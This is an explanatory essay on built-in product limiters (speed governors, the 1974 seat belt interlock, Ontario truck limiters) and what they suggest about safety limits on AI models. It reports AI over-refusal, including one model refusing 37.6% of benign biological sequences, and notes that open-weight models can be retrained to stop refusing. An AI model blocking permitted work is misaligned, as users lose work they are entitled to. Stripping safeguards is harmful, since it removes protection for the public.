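# What Built-in Product Limits, from Speed Governors to Drone Geofencing, Suggest about Restricting AI

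## What a limiter is and why a buyer might not want one

A limiter is a part or program built into a product that stops or discourages a use the product would otherwise allow. A speed governor on a truck is one example. Another is software that keeps a drone out of the airspace around an airport, a form of geofencing, which means limiting what a device does according to its location. Many copiers and printers have a program that detects banknotes and halts the job. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) now build similar limits into their models, so that a chatbot will help with chemistry homework but decline to explain how to make a nerve agent. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States argue over which limits to require. The limits on cars, copiers and drones have a longer history, going back to the 1920s, which offers some evidence on how buyers react to limiters, how often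 people defeat them and what they achieve.

A limiter stops a product from doing something it could otherwise do. A car that could reach 180 mph but cuts its own power at 155 has a limiter, while a car whose engine can't go past 90 does not. Similarly, an AI model is limited if it can describe a chemical synthesis but declines to do so, but not if it never learned any chemistry. An airbag isn't a limiter either, because it adds to the price of a car without restricting what the driver can do.

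In *Should We Make Crime Impossible?*, the legal scholar Michael Rich (2013) studied a narrower group that he called "impossibility structures", which are government mandates that aim to make a crime practically impossible for everyone. In Rich's terms, ordinary law enforcement tells people that they "shouldn't" do something, while an impossibility structure ensures that they "can't". For example, a red-light camera leads to punishment for drivers who choose to run the light, while a device that brakes the car at a red light removes that choice. Rich excludes limits that companies adopt on their own and limits that a court imposes on one person, such as the breath-test lock on a convicted drunk driver's ignition, but these are also limiters because they take a use away.

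Limiters differ in how much control they leave the user. A soft limiter warns or resists, but the user can override it or switch it off. Ford's *Speed Limiters*, a web page for car buyers, describes one that the driver sets with switches on the steering wheel and can override to overtake. It takes effect again once the car has slowed. A hard limiter gives the user no means to override it. Intelligent speed assistance (ISA), a system that detects the local speed limit and warns the driver or slows the car, comes in both kinds.

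"Hard" describes what the maker offers, and a determined user may still get past a hard limiter. Circumvention means defeating a limiter by tampering, by deception, or by switching to a product without one. Some circumvention is slow work that someone has to repeat for each unit, such as disabling the governor on a truck. But when millions of copies of a product run the same program, one discovery can defeat the limiter on all of them. Security engineers call this a class break.

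A limiter gets into a product because buyers ask for it, makers agree on it, or the law requires it. Buyers do ask for some, and the Ford system is a selling point. Some fleet operators also use limiters with a single fixed top speed, according to *Most drivers would be OK with anti-speeding tech in vehicles, survey shows* (2024), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund. Fleet operators are probably more willing to buy limiters because someone else has to drive with them.

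Makers add other limiters without a customer asking. Many modern cars can't go faster than 155 mph (Ionescu, *How Speed Governors Could Save Lives*, 2023), and that figure began as an understanding among German carmakers. Region locks, which stop a DVD player from playing discs bought in another country, are less popular. In *How to Fix Cars By Breaking “Felony Contempt of Business Model”* (Pluralistic, 2022), Cory Doctorow calls limits that customers didn't ask for and would pay to remove "anti-features".

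A mandate is a legal duty to build in a limiter or keep it working. Its main attraction is that it reaches more people than voluntary adoption would. Rich gives the example of a burglar-proof town, where many homeowners might put bars on their windows unprompted, some never would, and a law would get most of the rest to do it.

### Limits on AI

AI limits come in four basic kinds. The most familiar is the trained refusal. Developers train a model on examples of what to answer and what to turn down, so that it declines requests their rules forbid. The second kind is the filter, a separate program that reads what the user sends and what the model writes, and blocks exchanges that look dangerous. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a filter at the AI company Anthropic in which a check that uses little computing power screens all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a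 more accurate check that uses more. The third is restricted access, in which the developer keeps the model on its own computers and decides who may use it. Under tiered access, vetted users, such as security researchers, face fewer restrictions than the general public. Finally, a limit can be built into the chips that run AI. For example, a feature could stop a processor from working in a country where its sale is illegal.

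Most of these are hard limiters, since they include no override for ordinary users. Anyone can download, run and alter an open-weight AI model's trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior. The developer's filters and account checks do not apply to a copy on someone else's computer, and that person can also retrain the model to stop refusing requests.

### The buyer's calculation

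Suppose a dealer offers two cars at the same price, identical except that one cannot exceed the speed limit. The buyer of the limited car loses some time on every clear road. She also has to put up with false blocks, in which the limiter mistakenly stops a lawful or harmless use, as when the car misreads a sign and holds her to 30 mph on a freeway. In return she gets a somewhat safer car and no speeding tickets. But much of the benefit goes to other people on the road, who paid nothing for it. This is an externality, the economists' term for a harm or benefit that falls on people other than the buyer and user.

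In *What is the optimal speed limit on freeways?*, van Benthem (2015) studied the western United States, where states raised many limits in 1987 and 1996. Raising a limit by 10 mph made traffic only 3 to 4 mph faster, but it increased accidents by 9–15%, fatal accidents by 34–60%, and air pollution near the freeways. He put the social costs at two to seven times the social benefits. Many individual drivers still benefited overall. The result depends on the value of a statistical life, which is the sum people will pay to prevent one death. If that value is $6 million or less, going faster benefits a driver who counts only his own time, fuel and risk. Once the harm to everyone else is counted, higher limits are worthwhile only if the value is below $0.9–2.0 million. At $4 million, for example, a limiter that prevented speeding would benefit society but leave the driver worse off.

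Drivers' survey answers fit this fairly well. *Attitudes Toward Speeding* (Steinbach, McDonough and colleagues, 2026), a study for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, surveyed more than 16,000 US drivers. Of these, 51% wanted a speeding alert in their next car, 35% wanted a limiter they could override, and 23% wanted one they could not. Another 40% did not want the overridable limiter themselves but did want it in the cars of at least half the groups on a list that included young drivers and people with serious speeding offenses, where it would protect respondents without restricting their own driving.

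Another possible reading is that most people trust their own driving more than other people's. In the focus groups that preceded the survey, drivers talked more about control than about benefits and drawbacks. "I'm just trying to drive my car, man," one said of the hard limiter. Participants generally accepted the same device for people who drive for a living.

Not all buyers reject limiters. In the IIHS survey of 1,802 drivers, 52% found a system that restricts acceleration acceptable, against 64% for one that only warns. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 35% and 23% above, because IIHS assumed a version that drivers could switch off and scored acceptability from several questions. Around 70% of drivers would want ISA in their next car if their insurer cut the premium on evidence that they don't speed. Such a discount would give the buyer part of the benefit that would otherwise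 go to strangers.

Without such a payment, makers have little reason to offer the limiter. Streetsblog USA's *The Ultimate Solution to Impaired Driving Is Within Reach* (2023) argues that few consumers would pay extra for a system that keeps drunk people from driving, so carmakers have been slow to bring these systems to market and will need a legal push.

### False blocks when harm is rare

False blocks matter because most people are not trying to do anything wrong, and even an accurate limiter can end up blocking mostly harmless requests. Suppose an online service receives 10,000 requests, one of them harmful, and its limiter stops 99% of harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones. It will almost certainly stop the harmful request, but it will also stop about 100 harmless ones, so about 99% of the requests it blocks will be harmless.

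*Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) gives the general formula. Let p be the share of requests that are harmful, T the share of harmful requests that the limiter stops, and F the share of harmless requests that it stops. Then the share of all blocks that hit a harmful request is

pT / (pT + (1 − p)F)

With p = 0.0001, T = 0.99 and F = 0.01, this comes to just under 1%. Raising T to 1 barely changes it, but cutting F a hundredfold, to 0.0001, raises it to about 50%. So when harm is rare, the result depends almost entirely on the false-block rate. Stefan Axelsson made this point in 2000 about software that detects computer break-ins, and *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) says the field still had no clear idea of how low a false alarm rate needs to be.

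The same arithmetic has helped to delay a real mandate. In 2021 the US Congress ordered a rule that new cars must detect a drunk driver and prevent or limit driving. By February 2026 the road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), had not issued the rule. NHTSA's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026) gives false blocks as one of the reasons. Americans make about 227 billion car trips a year. NHTSA also cites an estimate of 127 million episodes of drunk driving in 2020, or roughly one trip in 1,800 if each episode is a single trip. The agency told Congress that even a system with 99.9% accuracy could make "millions to tens of millions" of errors a year, and it knew of no technology that was claimed to come close to that accuracy.

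The agency's range looks low. If every car had the system, a 0.1% error rate over 227 billion trips would produce 227 million errors, nearly all of them affecting sober people. The system would stop about 1.8 sober drivers for each drunk one, and it would wrongly stop a sober person who drives three times a day about once a year. Auto Innovators (2024), the US carmakers' association, had warned NHTSA that sober drivers might not tolerate even occasional mistakes.

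For AI, the measured rates vary enormously. Anthropic reports that its first filter added 0.38 percentage points to the share of harmless requests that its model refused, and that a version from January 2026 refused 0.05% of them over a month of real use. In the example above, that would mean 38 and then 5 harmless requests blocked out of 10,000, instead of 100. Rates in a sensitive field can be far higher. *BioFirewall* tested how three Anthropic models responded to toxin sequences and to benign biological sequences:

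| Model | Refused, toxin sequences | Refused, benign sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.8% | 37.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.4% | 6.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% |

*BioFirewall* (2026) shows that caution alone does not explain a high rate of false blocks. Opus 4.8 caught nearly as many toxins as Sonnet 5 with about a sixth of the false blocks. Haiku 4.5 let every toxin through and rejected only one sequence, a benign one that it flagged as containing invalid codes.

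An average can also hide differences between users. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) tested a range of AI safeguards on 1,000 ordinary safe requests and 200 safe requests that contained alarming words. The safeguards blocked the second group more often. Presumably a toxicologist or a crime novelist runs into many more false blocks than someone planning a holiday.

A limiter with 100 false blocks per catch can still be worth having. If the harmful request would have helped someone spread a disease, stopping it matters more than annoying 100 users. But those users are the customers, and the people the limiter protected will probably never hear of it.

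### Five features that may decide a limiter's fate

Some limiters have lasted for decades and others barely a year. Five features might explain the difference: who gains from the limiter, how often it blocks harmless use, how many firms must cooperate, whether a substitute without a limiter is on sale, and whether anyone inspects for tampering.

Buyers' incentives suggest that a limiter is most likely to succeed when the person who pays for it also benefits from it and when it rarely blocks legitimate use. The seat belt interlock of the 1970s, which kept a car from starting until the driver buckled up, is an awkward case. It mainly protected the driver, but public outcry still ended it.

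The number of firms matters because someone has to install a limiter. In *Gatekeepers*, Kraakman (1986) asked when the law should hold people responsible for misconduct they did not commit but could have prevented, such as an accountant whose client commits fraud. For products, the practical difficulty is often the number of manufacturers. A regulator can bring three manufacturers together but not three thousand, and any manufacturer that leaves out the limiter can sell to customers who dislike it.

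Early PC software often came with elaborate copy protection. By the 1990s, according to MIT Technology Review's *You Bought It. Who Controls It?*, consumer resistance had driven it back to niche products such as computer-aided design programs. A buyer who needed a particular design program had fewer alternatives than a buyer of word processors. A ban on versions without a limiter can stop buyers from switching to them, provided that it also reaches imports, second-hand goods and, for AI, files that anyone can copy.

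Inspection comes last because it concerns the years after the sale. A car leaves the factory with a working limiter, then spends a decade or more with an owner who may want to remove the limiter. An annual roadworthiness test might catch the tampering if it covers the limiter. An AI developer that runs a model on its own computers can inspect its limiter much more easily, because the limiter stays on those computers and the developer can monitor attempts to get past it.

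## Speed governors and the seat belt interlock, 1923 to 1974

In 1923 voters in Cincinnati, Ohio, voted on whether every car in the city should have a speed governor, a mechanical device that would limit the car to 25 mph. Dawid (2012), in *Traffic Fatalities*, traces the ballot to residents' outrage at how many children cars had killed. The city had set limits of 8 mph in the business district and 15 mph in residential areas in 1917, but motorists generally ignored them, according to *Cincinnati Magazine*. If those limits still applied in 1923, a car with a 25 mph governor could have exceeded both.

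An "Initiative Committee" announced in June 1922 that it would collect signatures for the measure. A lawyer chaired it, and the other members were two railroad men, the president of a rubber company and a letter carrier. They never explained their motives in public. All of the committee's $1,392.66 in funding came from one manufacturer, Walter Pentlarge, who had hit a four-year-old boy with his car in 1915. Opponents raised $7,365.50 from 2,200 donors and had the support of the Chamber of Commerce, the Academy of Medicine and the Central Labor Council.

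Some of the opponents' arguments were far-fetched, such as the realtors' prediction that property values would plummet, but others were practical. A governor could not limit the speed of a car coasting downhill in neutral. And because the rule covered every car operating within the city limits, visitors would have needed governors too, which opponents compared to building a wall around the city.

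The measure lost by 92,427 votes to 14,012, with 13% in favor. The gap in spending may have lost it some votes, but probably not enough to change the result. The voters' objections are harder to determine, because someone could reasonably accept governors on every car in the country but vote against a rule for Cincinnati alone. Traffic deaths in the city rose from 103 that year to 201 in 1934, and nobody knows how many of them governors would have prevented.

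Half a century later, the federal government did require a hard limiter in nearly every new car sold in the United States. The engines of 1974 models would not start until front-seat occupants had fastened their belts. This interlock raised belt use sharply, but the mandate lasted little more than a year.

### How the interlock worked

When the interlock arrived, only 12 to 15% of Americans wore their seat belts, according to *Buckling Up* (2004), a study by the Transportation Research Board of the US National Academies. NHTSA preferred airbags, which protect people who do nothing. From January 1972 it let carmakers choose between automatic protection such as airbags and a light and buzzer that ran for at least a minute if someone in front was unbelted. Nearly all chose the buzzer. Drivers silenced it by buckling the belt once and tucking it behind the seat, or by knotting the belt so that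 it could not retract. Once it was clear that airbags would be late, NHTSA ordered the interlock as a stopgap for cars built after August 15, 1973.

The interlock dealt with both tricks by checking the order of events. The starter motor would not turn unless each front-seat occupant buckled the belt, or pulled more than four inches of it out of its reel, after a sensor detected that the person had sat down. Leaving the belt buckled behind the seat no longer worked.

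The Detroit Bureau puts the industry's lead time at six months. *Effectiveness of Safety Belt Warning and Interlock Systems* (Cohen and Brown, 1973) describes a slightly earlier test of the design on rental cars in Fayetteville, North Carolina. Cohen and Brown fitted the cars with four systems in turn between September 1972 and January 1973. A counter in the trunk recorded each engine start and each time someone pulled the belt out. Renters used a belt on 23% of trips with no warning system, 51% with the buzzer, 49% with a buzzer that also checked the order of events, and 56% with the full interlock.

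Only 94 people drove the interlock cars, and the differences among the three equipped systems were not statistically significant. The 56% is also oddly low, since an interlock that worked as intended should have produced a figure near 100%. Either many renters found a way past it within days or the counters missed some belts. The renters were also about 95% male and mostly traveling on business, and nearly a third of them said they would disconnect the system if it were in their own car.

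NHTSA had this report in April 1973, four months before the rule took effect. It had also tested interlocks on government cars in 1971 and recorded 95% belt use, but the drivers were government employees. Studies of the buzzer had conflicting results. Ford observed 54% belt use in cars with a buzzer and 29% in cars without, while IIHS found 18% and 16%. Ford also noticed that people who had owned the car for three months wore belts less than people who had owned it for one month. None of this research tested how ordinary owners would treat an interlock over a year or two.

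### What the interlock did to belt use

The interlock got more people to wear seat belts. Robertson's 1975 study, as the Transportation Research Board describes it, counted belt use at 138 sites in and around six cities. In 1974 cars, which had the interlock, 59% of drivers wore some kind of belt, compared with 28% in 1973 cars, which had only the buzzer. The buzzer seems to have made little difference, since belt use in 1972 cars was 25% with it and 23% without it.

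Shoulder belt use rose even more, from 7% to 48%, but the interlock was not the only cause. The 1974 cars also had a shoulder belt permanently joined to the lap belt, so anyone who buckled one usually put on both. The share of people wearing any belt is therefore a fairer measure of the interlock's effect.

NHTSA paid for a larger count in 19 cities. For *Safety Belt Interlock System*, Westefeld and Phillips (1975) sent observers to intersections to look into stopped cars and write down the license numbers. State motor vehicle departments then confirmed the model years. The confirmed observations covered 29,751 drivers and front passengers in 1974 cars and 8,276 in 1973 cars.

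| Month | 1974 cars, lap and shoulder belt | 1974 cars, any belt | 1973 cars, any belt |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1974 | 64% | 76% | 27% |
| April 1974 | 57% | 68% | 28% |
| July 1974 | 44% | 73% | 24% |
| October 1974 | 41% | 51% | 28% |
| February 1975 (model year not confirmed) | 34% | 48% | 27% |

Use of the full belt fell by about a third between February and October 1974, though not in every month. The share wearing any belt was nearly as high in July as in February, and most of the drop came between July and October, when Congress was debating the interlock. The debate may have encouraged people to disconnect it, though the survey cannot show this. Even in February 1975, belt use was well above that in cars a year older.

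The interlock also led some people who had not usually worn belts to wear them. Westefeld and Phillips telephoned 2,226 drivers of 1974 cars. Of those who said they did not usually wear a belt in an older car, 52% said they wore one in the new car.

The gains eventually shrank to very little. In a later NHTSA survey reported by Automotive Fleet, belt use was 29.2% in 1974 cars, 24.2% in 1975 cars and 21.1% in 1976 cars. By then many owners had disconnected the interlock.

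### How owners got past it

The telephone interviews also provide the best estimate of circumvention. A third of drivers (33%) said that someone had disabled the interlock in their car, and another 13% left it connected but got around it at least some of the time, for a total of 46%. The interviewers called a smaller share of drivers seen wearing belts than of those seen without them, which could have inflated the figure. But the belt use that drivers reported by telephone closely matched what observers had seen on the road, so the bias is probably small.

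The usual way to disable the interlock was to unplug the sensor that detected someone in the seat. Someone had to do this on each car, but it was easy. Other drivers buckled the belt behind their backs, hooked it to the door handle, or started the engine without sitting down. Another 23% of drivers wanted to disable the interlock but had not. Nearly nine in ten of these had not got around to it, and only 5% thought it too complicated. The share of interlocks disabled rose from 30% among people who had owned the car for up to six months to 40% among those who had owned it for 15 to 18 months. The overall rate almost exactly matched the one predicted from Cohen and Brown's renters.

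NHTSA could do little to stop people from overriding the interlock. A North Carolina firm sent new car owners a letter offering a $4.98 device called the Belt-Mate, which overrode it without any wiring. One recipient complained to his congressman, and Schneider (1974) replied in *FMVSS Interpretation* that NHTSA's authority over a car ended when the first buyer bought it. The agency could stop a dealer from disconnecting the interlock as part of the sale, but not afterward. Schneider called the sale of such devices "reprehensible" but conceded that it might be legal.

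### The backlash and the eight-second buzzer

The Belt-Mate letter was an advertisement, but it described a real defect. The sensor could not tell a passenger from a briefcase, a bowling ball or a bag of groceries, so a driver with one of these on the front seat had to buckle it in before the car would start. Mechanical failures also caused false blocks. Westefeld and Phillips found that 19% of drivers had experienced a malfunction, and 9% said their car had failed to start even with the belt fastened. About half of those with a malfunction were still driving with it. Even a perfect interlock would have annoyed people who wanted to warm up the engine or move the car a few feet in the driveway.

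Of drivers, 59% had an unfavorable impression of the interlock and 36% a favorable one. Some people objected to the principle of requiring it. *auto seat belts*, a 1974 column on the website of the conservative activist Phyllis Schlafly, complained that the system added $100 to the price of a car and argued that people who did not want such devices should be free to accept the risk.

Members of Congress received a lot of angry mail. In August 1974 the House of Representatives voted 339 to 49 to end the interlock requirement, as Time's *A No to Belts and Bags* reported. According to the White House's *Enrolled Bill S. 355 Motor Vehicle and Schoolbus Safety Amendments of 1974*, the final law barred NHTSA from requiring either an interlock or a buzzer that ran for more than eight seconds, and gave Congress 60 days to block any future rule requiring airbags. It also prohibited dealers and repair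 shops from removing federally required safety equipment, but made an exception for interlocks and belt buzzers, so garages could still disconnect them for owners. The Department of Transportation recommended that President Ford sign the bill, calling the belt section "the most favorable compromise that was attainable."

NHTSA then required a warning light and a buzzer or chime, each lasting four to eight seconds. The Transportation Research Board found no empirical basis for that duration. In the one direct test, researchers modified 818 rental cars at the Phoenix airport and watched drivers leave the lot. With the eight-second warning, 13.1% of drivers wore lap and shoulder belts, compared with 12.8% with no warning. The most effective of the six systems they tried added a circuit that checked the order of events, as the interlock had, and a light that stayed on until the driver buckled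 up.

### Belt laws and what US rules now allow

Belt use was still only about 14% in 1984. That year New York passed the first state law that let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt, according to *Motor Vehicle Safety*. Federal policy gave carmakers a reason to want more belt laws. Transportation Secretary Elizabeth Dole ordered them to phase in airbags or automatic belts, but offered to consider dropping the requirement if states with belt laws covered two-thirds of the population by 1989. The industry set up a lobbying group, Traffic Safety Now, to press for the laws. The campaign missed the deadline, but by 1992 belt laws covered 93% of the population.

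Belt use reached about 75% by 2002. The Transportation Research Board attributes most of the rise to belt laws combined with well-publicized enforcement, and differences among states support this. In 2002, belt use averaged 80% in states where police could stop a driver just for not wearing a belt. It averaged 69% in the others, nearly all of which let police ticket an unbelted driver only after stopping the car for another reason. Use was also about 6 percentage points higher where fines and court costs came to $30 or more. States that passed stricter laws may already have had more willing drivers, but publicity campaigns alone had achieved little in the years around 1970. By 2025, 91.3% of adults in front seats wore belts, according to NHTSA's *Seat Belt Use in 2025* (2026).

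The U.S. Code section *Nonuse of safety belts*, which descends from the 1974 law, still bars federal safety standards from requiring an interlock. Carmakers may install one voluntarily, but the Transportation Research Board found in 2004 that none was developing one. In 2012, Congress repealed the eight-second limit on buzzers and the exception that had let dealers disable interlocks and buzzers.

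By then carmakers had started going beyond the minimum. Ford had introduced a reminder that chimed on and off for up to five minutes, and early research linked it to a 7% increase in belt use among drivers. About 93% of 2022 models had a front-seat warning that sounded for at least a minute and a half, according to NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection, Seat Belt Reminder Systems* (2025). That rule will require the warning to sound for as long as someone in a front seat is unbelted and the car is moving faster than about 6 mph. The deadline for the front seats was September 2026, but an amendment with the same title (NHTSA, 2026) moved it to September 2028 because carmakers said they needed more time to redesign and test their systems.

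### Did the public reject compulsion or a bad device?

One explanation for the interlock's failure is that Americans will not accept a car that controls their behavior. Another is that NHTSA rushed out an unreliable device, attached to uncomfortable belts, when few people wore belts.

The first explanation has some support. In a 1978 national survey, people preferred automatic crash protection by two to one over being forced to wear belts, whether by an interlock or by laws with fines. But their answers were a poor guide to what they would accept, since most of the country lived under belt laws by 1992 and most people came to obey them.

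The reasons drivers gave for bypassing the interlock also point toward the second explanation. Inconvenience and physical discomfort were the most common, each mentioned by 12% of all drivers, followed by short trips at 11%. Only 31% of drivers found the shoulder belt comfortable. Just 5% of all drivers, or about one in nine of those who had bypassed the device, said they opposed it on principle. That count may be too low, since another 10% expressed a general dislike and 8% felt trapped, and either answer could reflect an objection to being forced to wear a belt.

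Low belt use made all these problems worse, because an interlock barely affects someone who would have buckled up anyway. The interlock inconvenienced roughly six people in seven in 1973, but at today's rate of belt use it would inconvenience about one in eleven. A well-made interlock would therefore annoy far fewer voters now, although a faulty sensor would still strand people who always wear their belts.

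The success of belt laws doesn't settle the matter, because a driver in a hurry can ignore the law and will usually get away with it. In Michael Rich's terms, she shouldn't drive unbelted under a belt law, but with an interlock she can't. People might accept the law and still resent the interlock. The reminders that buyers now tolerate are also soft limiters, since the car still moves.

The fact that the device wasn't ready seems to explain more of what happened in 1974, but the ban on requiring interlocks has prevented a second attempt that might have settled the question. The closest thing to a second attempt is a small IIHS study, described in The Day's *Seat belt interlocks can increase restraint use, IIHS finds*. The institute recruited 32 Maryland drivers whom police had recently cited for not wearing a belt, and tested a device that kept the car out of gear until they buckled up. IIHS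 concluded that such a device could raise belt use. But these drivers were volunteers in a borrowed car, much like the renters in Fayetteville, while the trouble in 1974 came from car owners.

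## Limiters on trucks, diesel engines and factory machines, 1990 to 2026

The seat belt interlock lasted little more than a year, but Australia and the European Union have required speed limiters on heavy trucks since the early 1990s. Many of the companies that bought trucks already wanted limiters, an advantage the interlock lacked. Even so, tampering was common, as it was with the emission controls required on diesel pickups and the guards required on factory machines.

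### How a truck's engine computer limits its speed

Most heavy trucks built since the mid-1990s have a speed limiter in the engine computer, which holds back fuel once the truck reaches a chosen speed. The computer calculates the truck's speed partly from the tire size and the gear ratio of the rear axle, so errors in those figures make the limit inaccurate. Because the computer can only withhold fuel, a truck can still exceed the limit downhill, a weakness that opponents of the Cincinnati governors pointed out in 1923.

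The truck's buyer decides whether to turn the limiter on and at what speed. Changing the speed requires the manufacturer's software and a password, which usually only the owner and service staff have. An employee driving a company truck therefore usually can't change the limit, but an owner-operator, an independent trucker who owns the truck, can do so unless a mandate sets it.

Australia began requiring limiters on new heavy vehicles in 1990, after a rise in deaths from truck crashes, with a maximum of 100 km/h (62 mph) for trucks over 12 tonnes. The EU followed in 1992 with Directive 92/6/EEC, which limited trucks over 12 tonnes to 90 km/h (56 mph) and buses over 10 tonnes to 100 km/h. In 2002 the EU extended the requirement to trucks over 3.5 tonnes. Crashes involving heavy trucks in the United Kingdom fell by 26% after the 1992 rule, according to Transport Canada's *Assessment of a Heavy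 Truck Speed Limiter Requirement in Canada*, but no study had worked out how much of the fall was due to limiters.

Ontario and Quebec introduced their own speed limiter mandates on January 1, 2009. *Evaluation of Ontario's Speed Limiter Program for Large Trucks* (Plonka, Byrne and colleagues, 2018) describes Ontario's rules. Trucks built after 1994 and rated at about 11.8 tonnes or more must have the limiter set to 105 km/h (65 mph) or less, which is 5 km/h above the speed limit on the province's main highways. Officers can plug a reader into the truck to check the setting. The law also lets them assume that any truck going 115 km/h or faster has no working limiter, a threshold that leaves some room for trucks gaining speed downhill. The usual fine is C$390.

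### Why large fleets supported the rule

The trucking industry asked for the Canadian rule. In late 2005 the Canadian Trucking Alliance, an industry association, called on governments to require limiters set to 105 km/h on every heavy truck traveling into or within Canada. Most large fleets already used limiters. Transport Canada estimated that at least 60% of North American fleets had them and that these fleets ran about 77% of the trucks. The average setting was 105 km/h, so the mandate would have required other truckers to do what the large fleets were already doing.

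The fleets used limiters mainly to save fuel and reduce crashes. A company that employs drivers pays for the fuel, but a driver paid by the mile earns more by going faster. A limiter lets the company keep the driver to a slower speed. Transport Canada estimated that a national mandate would save about 229 million liters of diesel a year, or 1.4% of the diesel that Canadian road vehicles used in 2006, and up to $200 million. It also studied two large carriers that had controlled their trucks' speed for at least 20 years. Drivers at both resented the limiters at first but generally came to accept them.

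Independent truckers suspected another motive. Jim Johnston, then president of the Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association (OOIDA), said the big companies wanted to "drive up costs for small-business truckers and hurt their ability to compete", as Heavy Duty Trucking's *Canadian Judge Rules Against Speed Limiters* (2012) reported. The fleets did have little to lose from the rule, which would have bound their rivals.

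But Transport Canada calculated that the extra fuel a truck burns above 105 km/h costs more than the time saved is worth. If so, the rule would have lowered many small operators' costs, and rivals without limiters would have had no cost advantage. They could still have promised earlier deliveries or hired drivers who disliked limiters. Owner-operators told Transport Canada that fleets with limiters would have trouble recruiting, though most fleet managers disagreed.

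OOIDA paid for a court challenge by Gene Michaud, an Ontario trucker whom the province had charged in 2009 with setting his limiter to 109.4 km/h. He argued that driving slower than surrounding traffic put him in danger. A justice of the peace acquitted him in 2012, ruling that the law violated his right to security of the person. A higher court reversed the decision in 2013, the Ontario Court of Appeal upheld the law in 2015, and the Supreme Court of Canada declined to hear the case in 2016.

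### What happened to crashes in Ontario

Plonka and colleagues, who worked for Ontario's Ministry of Transportation, compared crashes in the three years before the mandate (2006 to 2008) with those in the three years after it took full effect (2010 to 2012). They left out 2009 because officers spent the first half of that year educating truckers instead of charging them. Their data came from police reports on 189,830 vehicles in crashes on roads with a 100 km/h limit.

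A recession reduced traffic in 2008 and 2009, so a simple count of crashes would have been misleading. The researchers therefore measured the share of at-fault drivers whom police blamed for speeding. If trucks only drove fewer miles, all kinds of crashes should fall together and that share should stay about the same.

| Drivers | At fault for speeding, 2006–2008 | At fault for speeding, 2010–2012 | Fall in share |
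|---|---|---|---|
| Large trucks | 46 of 4,320 (1.1%) | 11 of 3,817 (0.3%) | 72.7% |
| All other vehicles | 1,544 of 41,928 (3.7%) | 1,117 of 43,694 (2.6%) | 29.7% |

The share fell for all drivers, so the limiters cannot account for all of the 72.7% drop among truck drivers. The truck drivers' share fell to 0.273 of its earlier level, and other drivers' share fell to 0.703. Dividing 0.273 by 0.703 gives about 0.39, so the truck share was roughly 61% lower than it would have been if it had fallen only as much as other drivers' share. Plonka and colleagues got the same figure from a statistical model.

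The result depends on very few crashes. If trucks had followed the general trend, police would have blamed speeding by about 28 truck drivers in the later period instead of 11, a difference of 17 over three years. With counts this small, a standard 95% confidence interval for the 61% fall runs from about 24% to 80%. The limiters probably had some effect, but its size is uncertain.

The results for slower roads raise a further doubt. The researchers also checked whether truckers made up for lost time on highways with an 80 km/h limit, and found that they didn't. The share of at-fault truck drivers whom police blamed for speeding fell from 1.37% (29 drivers) to 0.56% (9 drivers), about 53% more than the general trend. But a truck with a limiter can still do 105 km/h on these roads, so the limiter should have had a much weaker effect there. The fall was nearly as large as on faster roads, which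 suggests that something else was also reducing speeding by truckers, or at least how often police recorded it.

The police may have changed how they filled in their reports. Dills points out in *Crash data before and after the Ontario province's speed limiter mandate* that officers know trucks have limiters and cars don't. An officer who believes that a truck cannot speed may look for another cause of a crash.

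The evaluation is more reassuring about the danger Michaud described. If slower trucks led more cars to hit them, the share of trucks struck from behind should have risen. It was 10.0% of trucks in crashes before the mandate and 10.5% after, while the share for other vehicles rose from 18.6% to 21.3%. The study did not test whether slow trucks lead other drivers to take risks when overtaking.

Computer simulations for Transport Canada suggest that the effect of speed limiters on safety depends on traffic. Limiters set at 105 km/h made free-flowing traffic safer, and the gains were smaller at 110 km/h. When roads were close to capacity and vehicles were merging, limiters could make traffic less safe.

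### Trucks that sped with a compliant setting

Ontario's limiters seem to have slowed trucks down, whatever their effect on crashes. Before the mandate, about 59% of truck traffic at Transport Canada's Ontario measuring sites exceeded 105 km/h. In the winter of 2015–16, officers measured the speeds of 1,139 trucks on major Ontario highways and found that 20.5% exceeded 105 km/h. The two sets of measurements came from different places, so the comparison is imperfect. However, the same officers also measured 47 large buses, which did not need limiters, and 92% of them exceeded 105 km/h.

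That still left about one truck in five above the limit. From August 2014 to August 2015, officers with laser speed guns stopped 496 speeding trucks from Ontario and Quebec and checked their limiters:

- 239 (48.2%) showed the required setting of 105 km/h.
- 113 (22.8%) showed a higher setting.
- 138 (27.8%) gave no reading.
- 6 drivers (1.2%) refused the check.

Plonka and colleagues concluded that the 239 drivers had tampered with their limiters so that a check would show nothing wrong. This was possible because the device used to read the engine's settings displayed only some of them. More than half of these trucks (132) were going between 110 and 114 km/h, just below the speed at which officers could charge the driver regardless of the limiter's setting.

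The 48.2% figure covers only trucks that were already speeding, which leaves out most trucks with working limiters, so it is not the share of all Ontario trucks with a disguised limiter. If 20.5% of all trucks were speeding and 48.2% of those showed a compliant setting, then about 10% of all trucks were speeding with a compliant setting. Adding the trucks that gave no reading, some of which may also have had altered limiters, would bring the total to about 16%. These estimates are rough because neither sample was random.

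Even 10% may be too high, because some of the 239 trucks may have had working limiters. Ontario's law allows for a properly limited truck going somewhat faster than 105 km/h on a slope, and 76 of the trucks were going only 107 to 109 km/h.

Officials elsewhere also reported tampering. Australian officials put the rate at 10% to 30%. Swedish data suggested that 40% of heavy trucks exceeded their maximum speed, although that figure measures speeding, not tampering. Officials in Australia, Sweden and the United Kingdom told Transport Canada that they had too few people to enforce the rules, even with annual inspections and roadside checks.

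### Why the United States dropped its proposal

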